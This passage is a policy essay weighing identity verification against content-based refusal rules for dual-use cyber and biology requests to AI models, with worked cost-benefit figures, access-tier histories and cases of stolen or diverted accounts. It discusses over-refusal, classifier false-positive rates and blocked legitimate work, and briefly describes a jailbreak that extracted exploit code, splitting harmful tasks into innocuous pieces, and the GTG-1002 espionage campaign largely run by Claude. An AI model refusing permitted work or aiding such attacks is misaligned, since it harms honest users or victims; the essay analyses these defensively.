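- Answering verified senders is worthwhile if 5,940 is greater than 5*h*, which means *h* below 1,188.
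- Answering unverified senders is worthwhile if 3,960 is greater than 95*h*, which means *h* below about 42.

Each threshold is the number of legitimate senders per malicious sender in the group. Among verified senders, this ratio is 12 times the original 99. Among unverified senders, it is about 0.42 times 99, because 40% of legitimate senders and 95% of malicious ones are unverified.

| Value of *h* | Best rule without verification | Best rule with verification | Who is affected |
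|---|---|---|---|
| Below 42 | Answer everyone | Answer everyone | Nobody |
| 42 to 99 | Answer everyone | Answer only verified senders | 3,960 honest senders lose their answers, and so do 95 malicious ones |
| 99 to 1,188 | Refuse everyone | Answer only verified senders | 5,940 honest senders gain answers, and so do 5 malicious ones |
| Above 1,188 | Refuse everyone | Refuse everyone | Nobody |

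Between 99 and 1,188, verified users gain and no honest user loses. The only people who may be worse off are the victims of the five malicious senders, and the total benefit to honest users outweighs that harm.

When *h* is between 42 and 99, verification helps potential victims but leaves honest users worse off. At an *h* of 60, answering everyone yields a net benefit of 3,900 units and answering only verified senders yields 5,640, so the developer is right to switch. But 3,960 honest senders lose answers they used to get, and the 5,940 verified ones now have to complete a check to get theirs.

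High uptake makes matters worse for honest people who remain unverified. Suppose 90% of legitimate senders pass verification instead of 60%, and nothing changes among the malicious ones. The unverified group then contains 990 legitimate senders and 95 malicious ones, and the threshold for answering it drops from 42 to about 10. The people still in that group look more suspicious only because other honest people have left it.

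If verification is easier for malicious users to pass and 30% of them do, the likelihood ratio falls to 2. The developer should then answer verified senders only if *h* is below 198, and unverified senders only if it is below about 57. Verification still beats the text-only rule, which would have to refuse 6,930 legitimate senders to limit harmful compliances to the same 30. But the range of *h* in which verified users gain and no honest user loses shrinks from 99–1,188 to 99–198.

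These figures leave out the cost of checking. At an *h* of 500 and the original ratio of 12, verification is worth 3,440 units, and 5,945 people have to go through it. If each person sends one request, a check is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.58 of the benefit of one answer, counting the applicant's time as well as the developer's. If each sends 100 requests, the limit rises to 58 times that benefit. Verification therefore suits a professional who asks dual-use questions every day much better than someone who asks one a year.

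Wybitul expects the business case for access controls to get stronger as models improve, because their knowledge becomes more useful to professionals and more dangerous. In the worked case, doubling both the benefit and the harm leaves *h* unchanged, so the best rule stays the same. But using that rule now yields twice the gain, with no matching rise in the cost of checking a passport.

### What extra information guarantees

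The statistician David Blackwell proved a general result in the early 1950s that supports the weak conclusion. If discarding or blurring part of one source of information reproduces another, a decision-maker can expect to do at least as well with the first source as with the second, whatever their goals and prior beliefs. Discarding the credential from a request with a credential leaves the text, so having both can't be worse than having the text alone.

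A developer that knows who is verified can always ignore that information and follow the best text-only rule, which would give it 3,900 units at an *h* of 60. It departs from that rule only when it expects to do better, as when answering only verified senders gives it 5,640 units.

The result applies to an ideal decision-maker, and a real developer may differ from one in several ways. For example, it may not know how common the evidence is in each group. Suppose *h* is 500 and the developer believes that 5% of malicious senders are verified, when the true share is 30%. It answers verified senders and expects a net benefit of 3,440 units. It actually gets 5,940 units of benefit and 15,000 of harm, a net loss of 9,060, so refusing everyone would have been better.

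At that value of *h*, answering verified senders is worthwhile as long as fewer than 12% of malicious senders get verified. A developer could estimate whether the share is safely below 12% without knowing it exactly, but it would have to find malicious users who are trying to look honest.

Blackwell's result also assumes that the quality of the evidence is fixed, but a credential becomes weaker evidence once it unlocks a powerful model and more criminals try to get it. A developer that keeps using the old likelihood ratio can then be worse off than it would be without the extra information. A developer that revises its estimate and withdraws access when the evidence weakens is better protected.

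The guarantee applies only to the expected total, and it assumes that getting the information takes no time or money. The total can rise while honest senders in the 42-to-99 range lose, and the time applicants and reviewers spend on checks can cancel out a small gain. The total also depends on whose harm and benefit the developer counts. If the developer gives too little weight to the victims of attacks, it will let too much through even with perfect information.

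### Opening what was closed, and closing what was open

Wybitul makes two different claims about the trade-off, and they correspond to the two middle rows of the table above.

He first argues that, for false refusals, access controls can be a "strict improvement" if the developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users can then accept the refusal, as before, or complete the check and get an answer, so none of them loses an option.

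On safety, he argues only that the developer can make its checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. This is a weaker claim than that verification is a strict improvement in both respects. In the worked case, a developer that refuses everyone causes no harmful compliances, while one that answers verified senders causes five. The developer therefore still faces a trade-off, although 5,940 legitimate answers may well justify accepting those five.

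His second claim concerns questions that models currently answer. An attacker can split a forbidden request into ordinary questions, such as the one about viral surface proteins, and to prevent this the developer has to require verification for some material that is now open. Wybitul accepts that even a perfect system then burdens honest users, who must verify themselves to get what they already had. He suggests that developers try it on part of their traffic first and adjust the strictness of the checks and the classifiers. He thinks the default should perhaps stay as it is in many fields.

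He makes an exception for the biology of pathogens. He calculates that even if a badly calibrated system demanded verification for every question related to pathogens, it would affect only 0.85% of queries. He compares this with the roughly 0.5% of queries that Constitutional Classifiers wrongly refuse, and concludes that developers would probably accept that rate.

The estimate comes from the second version of the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of one million anonymized conversations with Claude, sorted by topic. Wybitul added up the shares of topics whose names contained fragments such as "microb", "virus", "immune" or "infect", excluding those with fragments such as "nutri" and "agric". A similar search for all biology topics gave 2.98%.

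This is a reasonable first guess, but the keyword search is crude. It includes "neuro" and "cell", which would pick up brain research and ordinary cell biology, and it leaves out "vaccin" and "toxin". The conversations also come only from the Free and Pro versions of Claude, so they exclude biotechnology companies that use the API, whose staff may ask far more questions about pathogens than the average subscriber.

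A small share of all queries can also be a large share of one person's work. Most users would never encounter the check, while a virologist might encounter it in nearly every conversation. Verifying herself once would solve the problem, but if she can't, she is refused each time, and she can't predict how often that will happen from the average refusal rate across all users.

Anthropic later imposed something close to Wybitul's badly calibrated system. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and because the blocks let it offer the model to people in other fields. Blocked users got replies from a less capable model. Verification could have helped them, but Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos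 5 Change AI Security* lists only approved biology researchers, Glasswing partners and the US government as having access to the less restricted Mythos 5.

### Whether the defaults tightened

The premise that unverified users keep the answers they had is partly a question of fact, and both companies' announcements bear on it.

On February 5, OpenAI opened a pilot of its trusted access program and introduced what it described as stronger baseline safeguards for all users. It warned that the new safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted its classifiers. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, people whom the classifiers flagged had their requests sent to the older GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, and could "regain access" to the newer model by joining the program. OpenAI hoped that very few users would need to join and planned to move from flagging accounts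 to flagging individual requests.

On April 7, Anthropic said that it would launch new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, and that professionals whose legitimate work they affected would be able to apply to a verification program. It released that model, Claude Opus 4.7, on April 16, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). The blogger jcmunera warned security workers that Opus 4.7 might refuse requests that had worked with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training, and verification could not restore any ability lost that way.

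Fable 5 was stricter still. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might go to an older model (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

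The defaults loosened again in the following months:

| Date in 2026 | What changed for users without approval | What approval offered |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | OpenAI sent flagged requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex without this rerouting |
| April 16 | Anthropic blocked risky security requests on Opus 4.7 | Removal of blocks on dual-use work |
| June 9 | Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its widest safety margin so far | Nothing on Fable 5 itself; selected partners had Mythos 5 |
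| July 1 | A new classifier on Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding and debugging | The same |
| July | Anthropic expected its classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than on Fable 5 | Fewer restrictions on Opus 5 from the first day |
| September | Fable 5.1 had about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code than Fable 5 | Fewer blocks on Opus models, which received the redirected work |

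The figure for Opus 5 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, and the one for Fable 5.1 from an Anthropic statement that Logan Kelly quotes on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. Kelly also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, but an intervention can be correct, so a drop in interventions is not the same as a drop in false positives. A benchmark of software engineering tasks provides better evidence of fewer mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the safety classifiers' trigger rate on this benchmark fell from 42% for Fable 5 to 5% for Opus 5, while the measures of resistance to attack barely changed. Ordinary engineering tasks seldom deserve a block, so most of those triggers were probably mistakes.

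So defaults did tighten when the programs opened. The usual reply is that the developers would have restricted more capable models anyway, with or without verification. OpenAI argued in April that defenses should scale with capability, and described how it had begun safety training specific to cyber work with GPT-5.2 and added safeguards with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. The training on GPT-5.2 came before the access program, so the program can't have prompted it. (At the time, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) interpreted OpenAI's approach as a shift away from restricting models and toward verifying users. OpenAI's own account suggests that it was doing both.)

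Fable 5 is also evidence for the reply. Anthropic gave it the strictest defaults when the verification program did not cover it and the formal access program for Mythos 5 had no launch date. The verification program did cover Opus 5, which had looser defaults. If verification were the main reason for tight defaults, one would expect Opus 5 to have the stricter ones. The models' abilities explain the difference better. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, while Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but was far behind at exploiting them.

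But verification may still have contributed. A developer that can offer professionals a way around a block loses less by blocking everyone else. In the worked case, the threshold for answering unverified senders falls from 99 to 42 when verification becomes available, with no change to the model. A developer that uses the new information well will therefore refuse some unverified people whom it would have answered before. Measuring this effect in 2026 would require a program that opened without a new model, but OpenAI's opened with GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's with Opus 4.7.

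Whether unverified users were worse off also depends on the baseline. A user whom OpenAI rerouted to GPT-5.2 still had the model she had used in January. A user whose request to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 got the best answer that Anthropic's general models would have given her in May. Compared with their own earlier access, these users lost little beyond some time and annoyance, but they fell behind verified colleagues and any attackers who had access to something better. Users of Opus 4.7 had a stronger complaint because a request that Opus 4.6 had answered could now fail outright, although they could presumably go back to the older model while it was available.

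Developers can also limit the effect of the premise's failure by using weaker evidence about people who have not applied. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company considers "a range of account trust signals" to reduce mistaken blocks, but does not list them. Developers could use such signals to separate more trustworthy-looking unverified users from less trustworthy-looking ones, and answer some honest users without requiring a document. An attacker who knew the signals could fake them, probably more easily than a professional accreditation.

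### Rules based on content alone

A developer could avoid verification and improve its rules about content instead. Linder and colleagues published their framework in February 2026, the same month OpenAI opened its program. Security experts rated prompts on the framework's five properties and ignored anything the sender said about their purpose. The researchers then looked for pairs of similar prompts that seemed to deserve different decisions, and adjusted the definitions until the prompts in each pair received different ratings.

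In one pair of prompts, the user asks how to make a program start automatically, first when someone logs into a Windows computer and then when a Cisco Meraki network device boots. Attackers use this technique to stay in a system they have broken into. Three established attack classifications put both prompts in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as low-risk and quite common among legitimate users, because many ordinary programs start this way. They rated the Cisco request as riskier, and thought that it required an expert and that legitimate users rarely made it.

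A developer can turn such ratings into a rule. The strictest example from Linder and colleagues allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Such a rule doesn't require users to prove their identity, treats a student and a bank alike, and gives a thief no extra access through a stolen account. It is also easier to inspect than a vague instruction to refuse malicious requests.

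Experts disagreed about some of the ratings, such as how much skill it takes to extract data from the file where Windows servers store password information. Linder and colleagues say the ratings of how often legitimate users make a given request are highly subjective, and they would prefer to base them on data. A developer with millions of users would also need to automate the ratings, which Linder and colleagues have not yet done.

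Even perfect ratings would give the two senders of an identical request the same score. In the worked case, content helps a developer estimate *h*, the harm of a bad answer relative to the benefit of a good one, while verification helps it estimate the number of legitimate senders per malicious one. The developer needs both estimates because a request should get an answer if that number is greater than *h*.

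Suppose the developer assigns the Windows request an *h* of 20 and the Cisco request an *h* of 300. With the shares from the worked case, everyone gets an answer about Windows, but only verified senders get one about Cisco. Linder and colleagues also describe a request to delay a hospital's switch to emergency power unless the sender's user account is still active. The delay could kill patients, and hardly any honest engineer would ask for it. The request's *h* might be far above 1,188, in which case the developer should refuse everyone.

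Linder and colleagues treat verification as a complement. They suggest tiers that run from basic registration to a full identity check, with the framework defining what each tier may ask for. They say this "would not eliminate dual-use risks" but could balance them better. They also propose estimating how often malicious users make each request, because the ratio of malicious to legitimate use may matter more than legitimate use alone. The worked case began by assuming this number, with 100 malicious senders in 10,000.

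Verification might also help against attackers who split a harmful task into pieces that each look minor, as happened in the GTG-1002 attack. Linder and colleagues' framework handles this poorly because it rates one prompt at a time. A developer that monitors whole accounts could notice the pieces adding up, unless the attacker spreads them over many accounts. An identity check makes it harder to use many accounts, but only for requests that need approval. If each piece is harmless enough for the default tier, the attacker can send them all without verification, and Wybitul's second claim applies again, with its drawbacks for honest users.

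### Help from models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer has no account to check. If an attacker can get the same help from such a model, refusing the attacker achieves nothing, while honest users who are unverified still lose an answer. OpenAI conceded in February that many capable models would soon be widely available, some of them open-weight, and Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread soon.

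The jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 shows how far other models can substitute for a restricted one. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a series of open-weight models. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

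Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted to show the jailbreak was minor. If the result is right, the classifier Anthropic then trained mainly took away help that attackers could get elsewhere. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The worked case can account for this objection. Let *s* be the share of refused malicious users who would get equally good help elsewhere, and *t* the same share for legitimate users. A refusal then prevents only (1 − *s*) of the harm and loses only (1 − *t*) of the benefit, so the developer should replace *h* with *h*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *t*). If both groups can switch equally easily (*s* = *t*), the best rule stays the same, although the choice of rule matters less.

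Attackers can probably switch to open-weight models more easily than defenders can. A criminal can download any of these models, while a hospital's security team may need permission to use a new one and hardware to run it. If *h* is 500, and 90% of attackers but only half of defenders can switch, the effective value of *h* falls to 100. That is almost low enough for the developer to answer everyone without checks. The objection therefore supports looser defaults on tasks that open-weight models already do well, but gives little reason to refuse professionals.

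It is weaker for the newest abilities, which open-weight models don't yet have. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. For a new ability, *s* may be close to zero, and it would approach 1 as downloadable models catch up. A developer should then relax its restrictions on each ability over time and keep its checks for the newest ones. Anthropic's defaults have moved in this direction, whatever its reasons. In June, Fable 5 blocked requests to find vulnerabilities, and in July, Opus 5 allowed them for source code. By September, according to Kelly, Fable 5.1 could identify vulnerabilities but still could not develop exploits for them.

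A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose verified users find a flaw in a common program with a new model, and the program's maker publishes a fix within three months. An attacker who has to wait six months for an equally capable open-weight model will be unable to use the flaw on any computer with the fix installed. Defenders would lose this head start if the model refused everyone, because they would have to wait too, or if it answered everyone, because attackers could start when they did.

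The delay protects only systems whose owners repair them before it ends. A hospital that takes a year to install updates would still have the flaw for nine months after the attacker got a model that could find it. The published fix might make the attack easier by showing where the flaw is.

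## Stolen, shared and misused access

In the worked case, 5 of the 100 malicious senders were assumed to use verified accounts. This can happen in four ways, each of which lowers the likelihood ratio. In the table, a login secret is a password, API key or token that lets its holder act as an account.

| Failure | Who is using the account | Main safeguards | What an identity check contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
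| False admission | An impostor with forged papers, or the staff of a front company | Stricter checks before approval | It is the main defense |
| Account takeover | A thief who has the user's login secret | Phishing-resistant login, short-lived tokens, protected devices | Almost nothing, because it examined the rightful owner |
| Diversion | Someone to whom the approved user gave access or results | Seat limits, contracts, network controls, monitoring | A name to hold responsible |
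| Misuse by a genuine professional | The approved user | Monitoring, supervision by the employer, fear of punishment | A name to hold responsible |

A thief who takes over an account bypasses the identity check. A professional who decides to misuse her own access has already passed it, because everything she submitted was true. Checking her passport again would give the same result, so it wouldn't distinguish her from her honest colleagues.

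Developers can also admit people by mistake. OpenAI has told some individual users of Daybreak Blue that it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed their access. It called this its own error and invited them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI does not say what went wrong or how many accounts were affected. If the fault let people through unchecked, removing all of them was the safe choice, but some honest defenders presumably lost access too.

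### Storm-2139

The best-documented theft of access to AI models affected ordinary business customers. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content. The keys were for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

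Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) attributes the thefts to a network it calls Storm-2139. Members collected login credentials that customers had left publicly exposed, altered what the AI services would do, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful content. Much of the output was nonconsensual sexual imagery of celebrities.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website the network relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. The number of buyers is uncertain. One email to Microsoft's lawyers mentioned a relay with more than 3,500 users, but some of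 those writing to the lawyers were suspected members trying to blame one another.

The stolen keys belonged to real customers, so a stricter check on those customers would have made no difference. It could also have misled investigators at first, because the account records named the victims. In the earlier condition for deterrence, *pL* > *g*, *p* is much lower for a thief who uses someone else's account than for a user who has given a real name. Microsoft identified some of the people responsible, but this took a lawsuit and about seven months.

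### Unauthorized access to Mythos Preview

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organizations would get the model. The group had reportedly used it regularly since then, though not for security work. Bloomberg cited documents and a person familiar with the matter, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

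Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that information from an earlier leak helped the group find the model. The group still had access two weeks after the announcement.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a contractor's systems. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond the contractor's, according to The Next Web. All the press coverage relies on Bloomberg's reporting, so the details are less certain than the number of articles might suggest.

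If Bloomberg's account is right, a person with a legitimate position at a contractor helped outsiders get in, which makes this closer to diversion than to theft from a customer. The selection of Glasswing partners made no difference, because a program that vets customers does not examine the developer's own contractors and employees, who can also reach a model.

### The trade in accounts

Other people sell access openly. Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes findings by Okta, a company that sells login systems. Sellers on Telegram offer stolen session tokens for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Cursor, with bulk discounts and round-the-clock customer support. A session token is data that keeps a user logged in after they have proved who they are, so someone who steals it does not need the password or the second login step.

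Sophos, a security company, has seen sellers on underground forums offer API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. These sellers were new to the forums, but their posts quickly attracted interest.

Some sellers create accounts instead of stealing them. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports mass sign-ups under invented identities, and says it is highly probable that users in China are getting around regional restrictions this way. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a network that reportedly sells Claude usage to developers in China for as little as 10% of the normal price. The network includes "account farms", which acquire accounts in bulk, and parts of it exploit people who provide their biometric data.

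Those people matter for verification because a real face and a real passport can pass a check even when someone else will use the account. The trade also exists outside AI. Resistant AI's *I need a verified US account, how can I buy?* found sellers who routinely offer accounts that have already passed every required identity check. (Resistant AI has a commercial interest in the problem, as Okta and Sophos do.)

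There appear to be no public reports of anyone selling an account approved for security work. Such accounts are rarer than ordinary subscriptions, and for the higher tiers a seller would have to fake a profession as well as an identity. But OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access both admit individuals, so an account farm could use willing recruits to apply to both.

### The anthrax letters

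In biology, the 2001 anthrax letters are a case of suspected misuse by a genuine professional. That September and October, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins prepared and mailed the anthrax spores alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's research institute at Fort Detrick, where his job gave him authorized access to the bacterium. He also helped the FBI analyze material from the letters. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, and the Department of Justice closed the case in February 2010.

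No court ever tested the evidence against Ivins. Some of it was genetic evidence that investigators used to link the spores in the letters to a flask in his care. The FBI asked the National Academies to review the science, and their committee reported in 2011 that the genetic findings were consistent with that link but did not prove it. The committee also found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and that the Department of Justice had overstated the strength of the link. Other people had access to the flask, so even a perfect match would not have singled out Ivins.

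If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the attack, checking his identity and credentials could not have stopped him, because he was who he claimed to be, had the expertise, and needed the material for his work. If the FBI was wrong, it spent years investigating a limited number of known scientists and still blamed the wrong man, which suggests that accountability can fail even when the authorities know everyone who had access.

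A developer's records can link each request to an account, but when several people use the same login, the account doesn't identify which of them made the request. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes one remedy for automated systems. Each program gets its own identity, and the log records its requests under that identity instead of under a shared key.

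### Making the login harder to steal

Attackers often take over accounts by phishing, in which a fake page tricks the user into handing over a login secret. Passwords and one-time codes are vulnerable because a user can type them into the wrong page. A passkey is a secret that the user's device stores and uses to answer a challenge from the website, so the user has nothing to type into a fake page. It also works only with the site the user registered it for.

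Phones and password managers can copy a passkey between devices, but a passkey on a hardware key stays on that small physical object. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, this makes a compromised account much harder and more expensive to create, validate and resell. It does make theft harder, but an approved user can still sell an account by handing over the key with it.

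In April 2026, OpenAI announced that individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models would have to turn on Advanced Account Security from June 1 (*Introducing Advanced Account Security*, 2026). The setting replaces passwords with passkeys or hardware keys, shortens login sessions, and alerts the user to new logins. Organizations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing.

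OpenAI at first accepted passkeys stored in software. In July, Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey by September 1 or return to default access. OpenAI's help page later gave existing users until October 1. OpenAI must be able to verify the key's model when the user registers it, and it rejects two models by name. A user whose account no longer has a qualifying key can lose approval and have to repeat the identity check.

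Advanced Account Security also turns off account recovery by email and text message, since a thief who controlled a user's email could otherwise reset the login. A user who has lost every key needs a recovery key saved in advance and must wait 48 hours. OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass these requirements. A user who loses the recovery keys as well may lose the account permanently.

Anthropic asks organizations to attest to a longer list of controls. It doesn't explain the purpose of each one, so the last column is an interpretation.

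| Control | Where Anthropic requires it | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login (a second proof besides the password) | All tiers | Takeover with a stolen password |
| Phishing-resistant login | Red Team and Specialized Access; Defense Access from December 15, 2026 | Takeover through a fake login page |
| Accounts on the company's own domain | Red Team and Specialized Access | Use of personal accounts the employer can't close |
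| Devices the organization controls | Red Team and Specialized Access | Theft from badly protected home computers |
| Outbound network controls | Red Team and Specialized Access | Diversion of results, and attacks on outside systems |
| Background checks | Red Team and Specialized Access | Misuse by employees with a known record |
| Single sign-on, and managed devices with malware protection | Specialized Access | Theft of session tokens, and access that outlasts a job |

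A hardware key protects the login, but the sellers on Telegram offer tokens that malware copied afterward. Malware protection guards against that theft, and short sessions make stolen tokens expire sooner.

Seat limits mainly restrict sharing by capping the number of people an administrator can admit, but they can't show that three people are using one seat. A hardware key makes sharing a seat less convenient because only one person can carry it at a time, whereas any number of people can copy an API key.

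OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Cyber to requests from an approved list of internet addresses. A thief who steals a customer's key can't use it from their own computer, but could still use it from inside the customer's network.

### How long a stolen key works

Software usually logs in with an API key, which works for anyone who has a copy. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, customers can choose when a key expires, from a few hours after creation to never. Legacy workspace keys keep working after the employee who created them leaves the company, while newer personal keys stop.

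The alternative is a short-lived token. With Workload Identity Federation, a program first proves its identity to a service its company already uses, such as a cloud provider. Anthropic checks that proof and issues a token for its own models. The token can last from one minute to 24 hours, according to Anthropic's guide, *Workload Identity Federation*. The default was an hour in June 2026 and is ten minutes in a later version of the guide.

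From December 15, 2026, organizations with Defense Access can no longer use static or long-lived API keys. Until then, they must replace their keys at least every seven days. Anthropic's help page is inconsistent about the two higher tiers. Under the application requirements, organizations must replace keys every seven days, but under the setup instructions, they must turn keys off. The stricter rule probably applies in practice to customers who use Anthropic's own console, because a workspace there stays inactive until it meets the setup requirements.

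Shortening the lifetime of login secrets can limit how long thieves are able to use them. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 5,000 approved accounts and thieves take over 0.5% of them, or 25, each year. If each thief steals one login secret and can use it until it expires, the total exposure per year is at most 25 times the secret's lifetime.

| Lifetime of the secret | Greatest total exposure in a year |
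|---|---|
| 30 days | 750 account-days |
| 7 days | 175 account-days |
| 24 hours | 25 account-days |
| 1 hour | About 1 account-day |
| 10 minutes | About 4 account-hours |

The average would be about half of each figure if thefts happen at random points in a secret's life. Hardware keys reduce the other factor in the calculation, the number of takeovers.

The table greatly understates the risk if the thief can renew the login. Anthropic's software automatically requests a new token before the old one expires, so that customers can work without interruption. A thief who controls the customer's computer, or has stolen the cloud password used to obtain the tokens, can get new ones in the same way. Anthropic warns that a long-lived secret earlier in the chain can undermine the short-lived tokens.

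Let *v* be the share of takeovers in which the thief can renew the login, *D* the number of days until someone stops the thief, and *T* the token lifetime in days. The total exposure from the 25 takeovers is then at most 25 × [(1 − *v*)*T* + *vD*] account-days. If *v* is 20%, *D* is 30 and tokens last an hour, this is about 151 account-days, nearly all from the five thieves who can renew. Cutting the token lifetime to ten minutes would reduce the exposure by less than one account-day, but finding those five thieves in 15 days instead of 30 would reduce it by 75. If every thief could renew, the exposure would be back at 750 account-days even with one-hour tokens.

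Account-days are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a thief who gets a working exploit in the first hour keeps it after the token expires.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Monitoring is the only safeguard in the table that could catch all four failures, because it covers what an account does after approval. Anthropic keeps most approved customers' data to allow this monitoring, and in May OpenAI said it would pair its most permissive model with misuse monitoring and limits on approved uses. If Anthropic sees policy violations, it can narrow a customer's access instead of ending it.

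Stolen, shared and misused access leave different signs. A stolen account might show a login from a new place or a sudden change in the kind of request. A shared account might look like one user working around the clock. A professional who misuses her own access is the hardest to notice, because her hours, tools and requests may all look normal even though her target is illegitimate.

Withdrawing access too readily also harms honest users. If monitoring detected 90% of the 25 takeovers in a year and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other 4,975 accounts, it would flag about 22 stolen accounts and 50 honest ones. A developer that suspended every flagged account would shut out more than two honest users for each thief, and would wrongly refuse every request those users would have made. It makes more sense to have a person review the flag first, or to ask the user to log in again with a hardware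 key. Most thieves couldn't complete that login, though it would not expose an insider.

### What the banned accounts show

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious security work between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combined the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm.

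Most of the 832 users were preparing attacks. While 560 used Claude to develop malware, only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users, and lateral movement distinguished high-risk users better than any other technique.

Technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a user tried had a similar correlation, 0.27. The attacker known as GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 for an espionage campaign in which Claude carried out much of the work by itself, but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users tried.

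These results fit the earlier point that certificates in offensive security prove skill but not intent. They are also evidence against the idea that keeping out unskilled applicants would keep out the most dangerous ones. But the study compares malicious users only with one another, so it can't show how they differ from legitimate users.

The study also cannot show how often vetted users misuse a model, because Anthropic's verification program opened in April 2026, after the study period. Guru and colleagues included only banned users whose activity they knew in enough detail, so the 832 accounts leave out people who avoided detection. The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second, but better detection may explain part of the increase.

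Anthropic has used the findings to update its detection systems, but the best marker, lateral movement, will be of limited use on approved red teams because it is part of their ordinary work. A monitor that treated it as suspicious would flag much of the tier, but ignoring it would mean missing a thief with a stolen red-team account. To tell them apart, a developer would need to know which network the team is supposed to be attacking that week.

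A later Anthropic report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, and that was illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's replies). This is mildly encouraging, but the most restricted models had few users, and Fable 5 had unusually strict classifiers. The report also seems to leave out unauthorized access that led to no known harm, since the Mythos Preview case falls within its period but isn't included.

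### Whether higher tiers concentrate the risk

An account that can get exploits is worth more to a thief than one that can't. Anthropic's test of its tiers recorded 34 successes in 50 runs under Red Team Access and 4 under Defense Access. By that measure, a stolen red-team account would be worth more than eight stolen defensive ones. Thieves can therefore use the tiers to decide which accounts to target.

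That doesn't make tiers worse than a single level of approval. Suppose all 5,000 accounts had Red Team Access and thieves took over 25 of them. If each thief attempted one such attack, about 17 would succeed. Now suppose only 500 accounts need Red Team Access and the other 4,500 have Defense Access. At the same rate of theft, the expected number of successes falls to about 3.5. Thieves would have to take over red-team accounts at about nine times the original rate to bring the total back to 17.

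Thieves might try to steal accounts in the higher tiers, but those accounts also have stronger protection. How much stronger depends on the organizations that hold them, because Anthropic relies on their attestations. Red Team Access is open to a testing firm with two certified testers as well as to a bank with a large security department, and a thief would look for the approved organization with the weakest defenses.

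A thief who takes over an administrator's account may also be able to admit accomplices, because the administrator decides who gets access. Anthropic's rules allow only members of the team named in the application, but Anthropic does not say whether it checks each addition. Because of the limits of 75 and 25 users, the thief could fill only the seats the real team had left unused.

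## What users give up in privacy

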